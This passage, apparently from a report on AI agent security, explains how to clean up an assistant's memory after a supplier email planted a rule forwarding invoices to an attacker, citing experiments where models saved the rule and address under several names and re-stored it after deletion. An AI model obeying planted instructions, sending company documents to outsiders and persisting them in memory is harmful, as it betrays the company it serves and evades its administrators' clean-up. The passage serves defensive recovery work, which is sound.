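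Deleting note 57 may not be enough, because the assistant could have saved its content elsewhere. In Leong's main experiment, four of the nine models stored the planted material under more than one name in all or nearly all undefended runs. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, saved the forwarding rule under one name and the attacker's address, as a monitoring endpoint, under another. An administrator who deleted only the rule would leave the address in memory. The document store contained a second planted text with the same address, which probably made such duplicates more common.

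Copies also appear after the attack has worked, when the assistant saves the invoice run as a past case or repeats the address in a session summary. GPT-OSS-120B restored the instruction even without its memory-reading tool, by rereading the planted document in a harmless session and saving the instruction again.

A clean-up that takes this into account could run as follows:

1. Suspend the assistant's privileged tools and its memory writes.
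2. Remove the supplier's email from every place the assistant can read, and keep a copy as evidence.
3. Use the write log to find note 57 and every record made while it was in the context.
4. Search all remaining records for the outside address, in case the log is incomplete.
5. Quarantine the matches and repeat the invoice task with a dummy email tool.
6. Restore the records that turn out to be harmless.

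If the company can't separate the poisoned records from the rest, it can restore the whole store from a backup. Tan and colleagues suggest rollback for heavily poisoned stores, where their method fails. Restoring a backup from before 3 March would remove note 57 and everything derived from it, but also three weeks of legitimate notes, including the stationery supplier's address. With a complete write log, the company can add back the later records that came only from trusted sources. If it doesn't know when the attack began, it may restore a backup that already contains the planted record.

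The source labels, tracking and history that Microsoft recommends in its guidance make this kind of recovery possible. If copies of a record keep its label, an incomplete clean-up also does less damage, because a copy the company misses still can't authorise an email.

Deleting or rolling back memory doesn't recover the invoices already sent, so the company still has to trace the affected sessions and tell Harlow which documents the attacker received.
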